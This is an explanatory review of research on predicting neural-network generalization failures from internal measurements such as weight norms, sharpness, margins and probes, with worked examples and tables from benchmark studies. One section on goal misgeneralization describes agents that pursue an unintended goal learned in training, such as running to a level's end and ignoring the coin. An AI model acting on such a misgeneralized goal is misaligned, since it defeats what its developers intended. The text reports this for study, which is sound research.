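# Can measurements inside a neural network predict generalization failures before deployment?

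## What is to be predicted, and from which measurements

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Generalization means giving right answers on examples outside that set. The usual check is to keep some examples out of training and score the trained network on them. This is good enough for many purposes, but some networks that pass it still fail in use. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the network's weights and in the signals that run through it that might appear before deployment.

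*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which testing on held-out pictures from the same source as the training pictures can miss a failure. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore sort every training picture correctly by shape, size or location alone. A network that used shape and one that used location would both score 100 percent on the training pictures and on the held-out pictures, where the objects appear in the same corners. If the objects were placed at random, the shape network would still get everything right, but the location network would do no better than chance.

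A bigger held-out set would not help, since the two networks disagree only on pictures that this source never produces.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline (the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished network) is underspecified if it could produce many different networks that perform about equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determines which network it produces.

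The paper's simplest example is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the early weeks, and more data from those weeks cannot distinguish them. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected with the first setting and less than 5 percent with the second.

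D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help on the training distribution, so any network that does as well as possible there will use them and will fail in the same way once they are gone. Internal measurements can't help anyone pick a better network after a structural failure, because the pool doesn't contain one. They would be useful in the underspecified case if they could identify a better network, since the pool may contain one.

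In a theoretical model from the same work, the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. Two networks with independently drawn first layers have the same error on the training distribution. But for each network, some small shift of the inputs sharply raises its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged. So a network's fragility depends on the shift, and anyone forecasting a failure has to specify, at least roughly, which shift they mean.

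*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) finds the same pattern in speech language models. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a model for shifted data.

The shape network and the location network have different weights, but people may not be able to interpret the difference. Even a measurement that separated the two networks perfectly could fail to show which one is better, because the training pictures give no reason to prefer shape over location. People want the network to use shape because of what they mean by "star".

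### A small classifier and its parts

An example network makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Suppose each picture is 20 pixels by 20, or a list of 400 numbers. A **layer** multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and, except in the last layer, sets negative results to zero. The first layer turns the 400 numbers into 50, the second turns those into 20, and the last turns those into 2. The network has 21,040 weights, not counting a few constants that the layers add.

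The numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given picture are its **activations**, also called the layer's features or its representation of the picture. The two numbers at the end are the **logits**, one for each class. If they are 3 for star and 1 for moon, the softmax formula turns them into probabilities of 0.88 for star and 0.12 for moon. The **loss** is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is about 0.13 if the picture shows a star and 2.13 if it shows a moon.

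The **gradient** is a list of 21,040 slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The **Hessian** is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change and so how curved the loss is around the current weights. Even for this toy network it has more than 440 million entries, so in practice people compute summaries of it, such as its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

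A **linear probe** is a small, separate classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit one to each layer without changing the network. A probe can also be trained on labels other than the network's own classes, to test whether a weighted sum of the layer's activations can predict some other factor.

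A probe for location cannot identify the location network from the training pictures alone. The labels "star" and "top right or bottom left" are identical on those pictures, so a probe can't tell which one the network uses. Pictures where the two labels differ would show which, but an investigator would already have to suspect location to choose them.

### Four things to predict

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. The deployment distribution is the source of the inputs that the network receives in use. The test distribution is the source of the examples used for scoring. In the literature, this can be either the training distribution again (an in-distribution test) or a deliberately different one (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, test).

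The oldest target is error on new data from the training distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalization gap as the error rate over the whole distribution minus the error rate on the training set. A network with 100 percent accuracy on its training images and 92 percent on new ones has a gap of 8 points. A poor network can also have a small gap. For example, one with 60 percent accuracy on its training data and 59 percent on new data has a gap of 1 point. But when every network being compared fits its training data perfectly, each network's gap equals its error rate on new data.

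Grokking belongs under this target. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) coined the name for a sudden rise in test accuracy, from chance towards perfect, long after the network has fitted its training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that this definition is informal. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) make it precise for a form of linear regression. They prove that the model first overfits, then does badly on new data for a long time, and eventually reaches arbitrarily low error on new data.

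*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a small classifier to show how this can happen. Each input has one core feature, which weakly but reliably indicates the label y (plus or minus one), and many nuisance features z, which are noise. The output is θy + z·w, where θ is the contribution of the core feature and w holds the weights on the noise. Chance patterns in the noise let the classifier fit most training labels quickly, while θ grows slowly. Accuracy on new data is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and ‖w‖ is the length of w. This is 51 percent when θ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 2.7, and 99.9 percent when θ = 0.9 and ‖w‖ = 0.3, though training accuracy can be nearly perfect at both points in training. In this example θ and ‖w‖ determine the accuracy exactly, but only because Gning and Dohmatob chose the data distribution. If the noise is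 different in deployment, the same classifier has a different accuracy.

A second target is error on corrupted inputs that keep their labels, such as the same stars and moons blurred or badly lit. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer, averaged over a set of corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small change an attacker could tailor to the particular network.

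In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) distinguish between different gaps that a measure might predict. If a network has 100 percent accuracy in training, 92 percent on clean test pictures and 70 percent on corrupted ones, the ordinary gap is 8 points, the gap from training to corrupted pictures is 30, and the gap from clean to corrupted pictures is 22. The 30-point gap is the sum of the other two, so a measure can correlate with it just by tracking the 8-point gap. Nakai and colleagues also warn that the network with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate on corrupted pictures.

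Another thing to predict is how useful a network's features are for new classes. The star-and-moon network cannot classify crosses and rings, because it has no logit for either. One can instead train a linear probe for the new classes on the last hidden layer and score the probe, as Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) do in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. If that layer encoded only location and not shape, the probe would score badly, even if the network classified stars and moons well.

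The last target is a network following an unintended rule or goal that happens to fit the training data. In classifiers, Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. In agents, which are systems that choose actions to earn a reward, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an agent getting low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. In the paper's best-known example, an agent learns a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent generally ignores it and runs to the end.

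Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training reward may not rule out an agent that heads for the right-hand end of a level instead of the coin. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in only 1 percent of training levels. Ignoring the coin then lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce such an agent. Underspecification therefore applies to goals as well as classification rules.

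*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reward-trained agents and adds a condition: the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. The definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, so it can apply to a system with no stored goal to measure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. If an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better model of the world makes it more competent at the wrong thing. A measure that correctly predicts fewer capability failures could therefore favour the more dangerous agent.

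### What each measurement needs

Measurements also differ in the information they use. The size of the weights and the spectrum of eigenvalues of each layer's weight matrix can be computed from the weights alone. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) addresses the common situation in which someone downloads a trained model and has neither its training data nor any test data.

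Access to the training data makes many more measurements possible, because one can then compute the loss and measure how it changes when the weights change. Sharpness, the learning coefficient and margins all require training data. Most later work follows the rule set by Jiang and colleagues that a measure may use the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not a validation set.

One can also feed the network in-distribution inputs, either from the training set or held out from it, and record the activations. Chou and colleagues define a "marker" as any single number computed from the weights and in-distribution data. Most of their markers describe the cloud of points that each class forms in the last hidden layer.

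Unlabelled deployment data are a larger step, since they carry direct evidence of the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method that needs only the network's outputs. They use labelled data from the training distribution to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, 10 percent of examples fall below the threshold. If 30 percent of deployment inputs then fall below it, the predicted error rate is 30 percent. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, note that unlabelled data can be used either to estimate one model's accuracy on many datasets or to rank many models on one dataset.

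Garg and colleagues prove that even the unlabelled inputs and complete knowledge of the training distribution determine accuracy only if an assumption about the shift also fixes how labels depend on inputs. Suppose that more pictures of large, star-like objects start to arrive. This could be because stars have become more common, in which case a borderline picture is more likely than before to show a star. Or only the mix of pictures may have changed, which leaves that probability the same. The unlabelled pictures are identical in both cases, but the error rate differs. Most methods assume the second case, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

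| Information needed | Typical measurements | Internal? | Weight-space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Norms, eigenvalue spectra | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and training data | Sharpness, learning coefficient | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and training data | Margins | At hidden layers | No |
| Activations on in-distribution data | Geometry of class clouds, linear probes | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled deployment data | Confidence thresholds | No | No |

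A measurement is internal if computing it requires more than the network's answers. An internal measurement is a weight-space measure if it describes the weights, or the loss as a function of the weights. Sharpness is a weight-space measure even though it needs training data, because it describes the loss around a point in weight space. Output margins are a borderline case because they need only the logits, but researchers usually study them alongside internal measures. Internal measurements can also use deployment inputs, by recording the activations those inputs produce. Forecasts based on deployment inputs use some information about the shift that forecasts based on weights and training data lack, and Nakai and colleagues treat the two as having different information budgets.

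## How generalization measures are scored, and what the first large studies found

Researchers usually can't convert the value of a generalization measure directly into the size of the generalization gap. If a network's squared weights sum to 400, for example, they can't tell from that number whether the gap is 3 percentage points or 9. They therefore mostly compare pairs of networks and test whether the one with the higher value also has the larger gap. How well a measure scores depends a good deal on which pairs they compare and how they combine the results.

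### Scoring a measure by the order it gives

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), counts pairs. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 8, 12 and 20 points, and a measure gives them the values 1, 3, 2 and 4. Of the six pairs, only the one with gaps of 8 and 12 points is in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ordering gives 1, a reversed ordering gives −1, and random values give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Since τ depends only on the order, even a τ of 1 does not show whether the best network's gap is 5 points or 25.

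Jiang and colleagues noticed that a measure can get a high τ for a trivial reason, such as detecting how many layers a network has while being otherwise random. Their pool had equal numbers of networks at three depths, so two networks picked at random have different depths two times out of three. The deeper networks usually had smaller gaps. Such a measure orders about 77 percent of the pairs that differ in depth correctly and half of the rest, which makes 68 percent overall, or τ = 0.362.

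Their remedy is the granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ (psi). A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. Take a group of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and compute τ within the group. The average over all the groups for hyperparameter i is ψᵢ, and the average over all n hyperparameters is

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ) / n.

The depth detector is excellent in groups where only depth varies, with a ψ of 0.909. In the groups for the other six hyperparameters, every network has the same depth, so the detector can only guess and its ψ is about 0. Jiang and colleagues report a Ψ of 0.11. (Their appendix tables give about 0.13, which is 0.909 divided by seven.)

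Ψ uses only pairs of networks that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, which make up 15,309 of the about 2.4 million pairs in the full pool, or 0.6 percent. It is therefore a better guide for a developer who adjusts one setting at a time than for someone choosing between two downloaded models that differ in many ways.

Jiang and colleagues also wanted evidence about causes. Suppose a higher learning rate lowers both a measure and the gap. It might reduce the gap through what the measure captures, or it might affect the two separately. To distinguish these cases, they used a test from causal inference based on conditional mutual information. Someone who knows that network A is shallow and network B is deep can already guess that B has the smaller gap. The score is how much the measure improves on such guesses.

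Formally, let V_μ be +1 if A has the higher measure and −1 otherwise, let V_g be the same for the gap, and let U be the hyperparameter values that one already knows for both networks. The conditional mutual information is

I(V_μ, V_g | U) = Σ p(U) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | U) · log [ p(V_μ, V_g | U) / ( p(V_μ | U) · p(V_g | U) ) ],

where the sums run over the values of U and the possible signs. If the measure adds nothing to U, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. Dividing by H(V_g | U), the uncertainty about V_g that remains once U is known, puts the score between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues repeat the calculation for different choices of U, with up to two hyperparameters known at a time, and keep the lowest result.

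The number of weights in a network scores zero on this test, because depth and width determine it. The best measures score only about 0.05. If A and B are equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that is right about 63 percent of the time scores 0.05. A measure that is wrong that often gets the same score, because mutual information does not depend on the direction of the relationship.

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference scored entries with a version of this test. But Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, doubt that it can identify causes. If three or more hyperparameters affect both the measure and the gap, controlling for only two of them still leaves a spurious link. Adding all of them to U doesn't help, because every measure would then score zero.

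### The 2019 study

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They varied seven hyperparameters and gave each one three values:

- depth (2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers)
- width (192, 384 or 768 channels per layer)
- batch size (32, 64 or 128 training pictures per step)
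- dropout (randomly switching off none, a quarter or half of a block's outputs during training)
- learning rate (the size of the steps)
- weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero)
- optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps).

All the combinations make 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. With five repeats and another round on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the total came to more than 10,000. They computed about 40 measures.

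They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01, and discarded the fewer than 5 percent that never got there. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap. Even with their rule, the small remaining differences in training loss had a τ of 0.149. They also left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) because augmented networks generalize better but fit the training data less closely, so a measure could do well just by detecting augmentation.

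To show what a good score looks like, they also ranked the networks by a "noisy oracle", which is each network's true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Measure | Overall τ | Granulated Ψ | Pairs in the right order when one setting differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 28% |
| Depth detector | 0.362 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 66% |
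| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 76% |
| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 | 74% |

The last column is (1 + Ψ)/2. Magnitude-aware sharpness is high when a small proportional change to the weights raises the training error to 10 percent. It had the best Ψ of any measure, and its ψ was positive for all seven hyperparameters. It beat the noisy oracle on Ψ but not on τ. Noise of 2 points often reverses the order of networks that differ in one setting, because their gaps tend to be closer together than those of networks that differ in several settings.

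Depth accounted for a larger share of the path norm's score than of magnitude-aware sharpness's. The path norm's ψ was 0.934 for depth and averaged 0.21 over the other six hyperparameters, compared with 0.82 for depth and an average of 0.46 over the other six for magnitude-aware sharpness.

Some rules of thumb did at least as well as the measures. "More dropout means a smaller gap" had a ψ of 0.969, compared with 0.148 for magnitude-aware sharpness in the same groups. For learning rate and weight decay, the rules of thumb and the sharpness measure scored about the same. A developer who knows how the networks were trained may therefore learn little from the measure, which is more useful to someone who doesn't know.

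The results barely changed when Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment. Across five runs, the Ψ of magnitude-aware sharpness had a standard deviation of 0.006. On SVHN, its Ψ was again about 0.52, but depth mattered so much there that the depth detector would have had a τ of 0.624, higher than the 0.568 of magnitude-aware sharpness. However, when they stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the Ψ of magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.256, below the path norm's 0.345.

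Among measures from the training process, the variance of the gradient across examples at the end of training also did fairly well, with a τ of 0.311, a Ψ of 0.292, and a positive ψ for every hyperparameter. Less intuitively, networks that were slower early in training, taking longer to reach a loss of 0.1, tended to have smaller generalization gaps.

### Why the results for norms surprised theorists

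A norm measures size. The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. If a matrix triples one coordinate and leaves a second unchanged, its spectral norm is 3 and its Frobenius norm is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.

The spectral bound combines the two. For a network with d layers, and leaving out constants, it is

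(‖W₁‖₂² × … × ‖W_d‖₂²) × (‖W₁‖_F²/‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²/‖W_d‖₂²) / γ².

Here γ is the output margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the largest other logit. Jiang and colleagues set γ to the 10th percentile of this margin over the training images. The product is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a small change in its input. The sum is larger when layers stretch their inputs in many directions rather than one.

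The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares each product, and adds up the results. If one route has weights 2 and 3 and the only other has weights 1 and 1, the path norm is (2 × 3)² + (1 × 1)² = 37. One can compute it by squaring every weight in the network, feeding in an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. Doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next doesn't change the network's answers, as long as the layers add no constants. It also leaves the path norm the same, but it changes the Frobenius norms.

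Theorists had proved bounds in which such norms appear. A typical bound holds with 99 percent probability and has the form

error on new data ≤ training error + √(μ/m),

where μ is the measure and m is the number of training examples. Smaller norms therefore mean a lower guaranteed ceiling on the error. Practitioners also knew that weight decay, which shrinks the weights, often helps. So there were good reasons to expect small norms to go with small gaps. Yet the ψ of the spectral bound was negative for all seven hyperparameters.

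This doesn't contradict the theorems. With 50,000 training pictures, √(μ/m) is below 1 only if μ is below 50,000, and almost all existing bounds are far too loose to be informative about networks like these. Suppose one network has a ceiling of 400 and an error rate of 0.12, and another has a ceiling of 900 and an error rate of 0.08. Both satisfy their bounds, since an error rate can never exceed 1, but the network with the lower ceiling has the higher error rate.

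Dropout is one example of how the order gets reversed, because more dropout almost always shrank the gap but also made the weights grow. In the groups where only dropout varied, ψ was −0.762 for the spectral bound and −0.833 for the distance between the trained weights and their starting values. This distance also had a negative τ overall (−0.263), contrary to some theories suggesting that networks which stay close to their starting weights should generalize better. The correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay, which Jiang and colleagues had considered as a possible cause.

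Depth reverses the order because the product has more factors in deeper networks, so it tends to grow with depth while the gap shrinks. To compensate, Jiang and colleagues replaced the product P of squared spectral norms with d × P^(1/d), where d is the depth. The ψ for depth rose from −0.909 to 0.909, and the overall τ from −0.559 to 0.102. But the new formula ranks networks of equal depth in the same order as before, so the other six ψ values stayed negative.

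The same change to the product of squared Frobenius norms raised its τ from −0.297 to 0.418 and its Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378. That made it one of the better measures in the study, although the change did not affect any comparison between networks of equal depth.

The norms did contain information about the generalization gap. On the conditional-mutual-information test, a version of the spectral bound that uses distances from the starting weights scored 0.056, slightly above magnitude-aware sharpness at 0.054. But its correlation with the gap was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, and most of the spectral bound's predictive power came from network depth.

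Later work found that even the sign of a measure's correlation with generalization depends on the set-up. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, trained 140 networks of seven depths to tell benign from malignant tumours in breast ultrasound images. When they trained until the error on the training images was 1 percent, the product of spectral norms had a τ of 0.406, compared with −0.559 in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

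In another experiment, Vakanski and Xian stopped training once the error on validation images no longer improved, as practitioners often do. The same product then had a τ of 0.275 with the gap and −0.516 with the error on test images. The shallowest networks fitted even their training images badly, so they had small gaps despite their high error rates. The study's most consistent measure was a variant of magnitude-aware sharpness that changes the weights randomly rather than in the most harmful way. In this experiment, though, its τ was −0.372 with the gap and 0.381 with the test error. Anyone using such a measure to choose a network would need to know whether it tracks the gap or the test error.

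Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, note that the large comparisons often looked only at the direction of changes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on increasing numbers of clothing pictures and recorded the path norm. With one common optimizer, SGD with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The error on new data barely differed between the three set-ups. A cut-off for an acceptable path norm chosen with one optimizer would therefore be useless with the other.

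### Looking for the worst environment

Ψ is still an average, and Dziugaite and colleagues argue that averages hide failures. They compare networks in what they call environments. An environment is a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as 2 or 3 blocks of layers with everything else the same. They train ten networks with each setting, using different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs. The sign-error of a measure C in that environment is the average over the pairs of

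½ × [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)],

where G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks. A pair counts as 0 if the measure orders it correctly, 1 if it orders it wrongly, and ½ if there is a tie. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. A coin flip has an expected sign-error of 0.5 everywhere, so its robust sign-error is 0.5 as well.

They also accounted for noise in the measured gaps. A test set of 10,000 pictures gives an estimate of the true error rate, so two networks with nearly equal gaps could be in the wrong order by chance. They ignored pairs whose measured gaps differed by less than about 2 percentage points and weighted larger differences more heavily. They dropped environments with too few usable pairs left.

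Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks using five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). With ten seeds for each of the 1,000 settings, this made 10,000 training runs. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one environment it was wrong about every pair that counted.

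The difficulty varied with the hyperparameter:

- **Training-set size** was the easiest. More data generally shrinks the gap, and most measures fell as they should, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided them by the number of training examples. Some measures based on Frobenius norms nevertheless rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Learning rate** was where the norm-based measures did better than the others.
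- **Depth** was hard, and many measures failed in most environments. The random-change relative of magnitude-aware sharpness did well when depth went from 3 to 4 blocks and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm was right about every change in depth.
- **Width** was hard because it made so little difference to the gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments survived the noise filter, and in those every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1.

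The averages partly match the 2019 results. The path norm and the measures based on random changes to the weights did well, and the spectral measures did badly. The results for depth differ sharply. Jiang and colleagues found a ψ of 0.934 for the path norm when depth varied on CIFAR-10, but in the later study no measure was much better than a coin flip, even on average, when depth varied on the same dataset. Both groups used the same family of networks, but Dziugaite and colleagues point to differences between the two pools, including that most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of theirs did. They also filtered out noise, which the earlier study did not.

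They use an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, to explain why a measure might work in one pool and not in another. It classifies an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. Training selects the shortest w for which w·x is at least 1 for every training example in one class and at most −1 for every example in the other. If w is short, the gap between the two classes is wide, and theory guarantees a low error rate. But multiplying w by ten changes none of the classifications, so the length of w is informative only because of how the training rule chose it. Under a different rule, length might not predict error. Similarly, the relationship between a measure and error may differ among neural networks trained with different optimizers or amounts of dropout.

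### The mean and the worst case

Robust sign-error, which scores a measure by its worst environment, can favor an almost useless measure over one that is usually right. A measure that orders every pair correctly in nine environments and every pair wrongly in a tenth has a mean sign-error of 0.1, which corresponds to a Ψ of 0.8, well above anything Jiang and colleagues found. Its robust sign-error is 1, the worst possible. A measure that is wrong 49 percent of the time in each of the ten environments has a robust sign-error of only 0.49.

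Even one environment where a measure fails can matter to a theorist. If a theory holds that small norms explain good generalization, an environment where smaller norms always accompany worse generalization is a counterexample, and it may show what the theory is missing. Dziugaite and colleagues examined one measure on SVHN and found ten depth environments where it failed. All ten had wide networks, low learning rates and the smallest training set, of 6,250 images. A theory that applies only to larger training sets could still be consistent with that result.

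The worst case also depends on how finely one divides the comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues merged all the comparisons that made the same change, such as 2 to 3 blocks, regardless of the other settings. The highest sign-error of some measures then fell well below 1, because each merged group averaged failures with successes.

Someone deciding what to deploy needs the sign-error in the environment most like their own choice. If they are choosing between two learning rates, it doesn't matter whether the measure fails when depth changes. The mean sign-error is a reasonable guide for someone who makes many small choices of the kinds the study covered. When someone faces a single important choice and nobody knows which environment applies, they have good reason not to rely on the measure, because it may always be wrong in that environment.

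Even the right sign-error would not measure how large a mistake is. Apart from the noise weighting, picking a network that is 2 points worse counts the same as picking one that is 20 points worse. Sign-error also doesn't show whether either network is good enough. Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the measures could predict the size of the generalization gap by fitting a line to each. Many had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess, so they carry some information about the gap's size as well as the networks' order.

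But a held-out test set measures the size of the gap directly. With 10,000 test pictures and an error rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. In the 2019 study, an oracle with noise of a full percentage point had a τ of 0.851, while the best measure had 0.484. These measures are therefore a poor substitute for testing on new data from the training distribution. They could still be useful when no labelled test data are available, or when the deployment data differ from the training data. Neither study tested them on data that differed from the training data, although Nakai and colleagues later applied both kinds of score to networks given corrupted pictures.

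## Margins and the separation of classes in hidden layers

Most of the measures in those two studies describe a network's weights. A margin instead measures how much a training example would have to change before the network classified it differently. Margins are attractive because wide ones guarantee a low error rate in support vector machines. In a deep network, however, the margin depends on the layer where one measures it.

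### The distance to the decision boundary

The **output margin**, which appears in the spectral bound, is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The **input margin** is the size of the smallest change to the picture that makes those two logits equal. A **hidden margin** is the size of the smallest change to one hidden layer's activations that makes them equal, with the later layers acting as the classifier. The points where two logits are equal form the decision boundary between their classes.

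Output margins are easy to compute but hard to compare between networks. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every output margin ten times larger without changing any of the network's answers. Input and hidden margins are distances to the decision boundary, so this rescaling doesn't affect them, but computing them exactly is intractable for a deep network. Researchers usually approximate them by treating the logits as linear near the example.

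Let x be the picture or the layer's activations, f_i the logit of the correct class and f_j the largest other logit. For a small change δ,

f_i(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≈ f_i(x) − f_j(x) + (∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)) · δ,

where ∇f_i(x) lists the slopes of f_i with respect to the entries of x (not the weights, as in training). At the boundary, the left-hand side is zero. The shortest δ that gets there points directly against the difference between the two lists of slopes, and its length is

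d = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the last layer computes the logits 4a + 3b for star and a − b + 4 for moon. A picture of a star has a = 2 and b = 2, so its logits are 14 and 4 and its output margin is 10. The difference between the slopes is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance to the boundary between the classes is 10/5 = 2. Moving 2 units in the direction opposite to (3, 4) gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, where both logits are 4.4. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constant by ten would raise the output margin to 100, but the slopes would also grow tenfold, so the distance would still be 2.

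The formula is exact here because the last layer is linear, but it can be quite inaccurate when the logits are nonlinear. If the star logit were a² and the moon logit always 1, a picture with a = 3 would be 2 units from the boundary at a = 1, but the formula would give 8/6, or about 1.33.

Hidden margins also depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying one layer's weights and constants by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change the network's answers, but it makes the activations in the first of these layers, and the distances between them, ten times larger. To correct for this, researchers usually divide the distance by the spread of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their variances over the training examples. If a and b have variances of 9 and 16, the spread is √25 = 5 and the normalized margin is 2/5 = 0.4. After the rescaling, the distance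 is 20 and the spread is 50, so the normalized margin is still 0.4.

### Predicting the gap with a regression

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, introduced this normalization and tested it on 756 networks, which they released as the DEMOGEN dataset. The networks came in three pools:

- 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10
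- 216 ResNets with 32 layers, also trained on CIFAR-10
- 324 of the same ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

For each network, they computed the normalized margins of the training examples at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, excluding misclassified examples. They summarized each layer's margins with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark where outliers begin. They then used linear regression to predict the generalization gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. They fitted the regression to nine tenths of the pool of networks, predicted the gaps of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every network had been held out.

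They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the average gap. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A score of 0.90 means the typical error is about a third of the standard deviation of the gaps.

| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
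| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without normalization | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins scaled by spectral norms | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

These results are strong, and they concern the size of the gap, which a rank correlation does not measure. Using several layers mattered most for the ResNets on CIFAR-10. Normalization helped less than one might expect, perhaps because networks from the same pool tend to have activations on similar scales.

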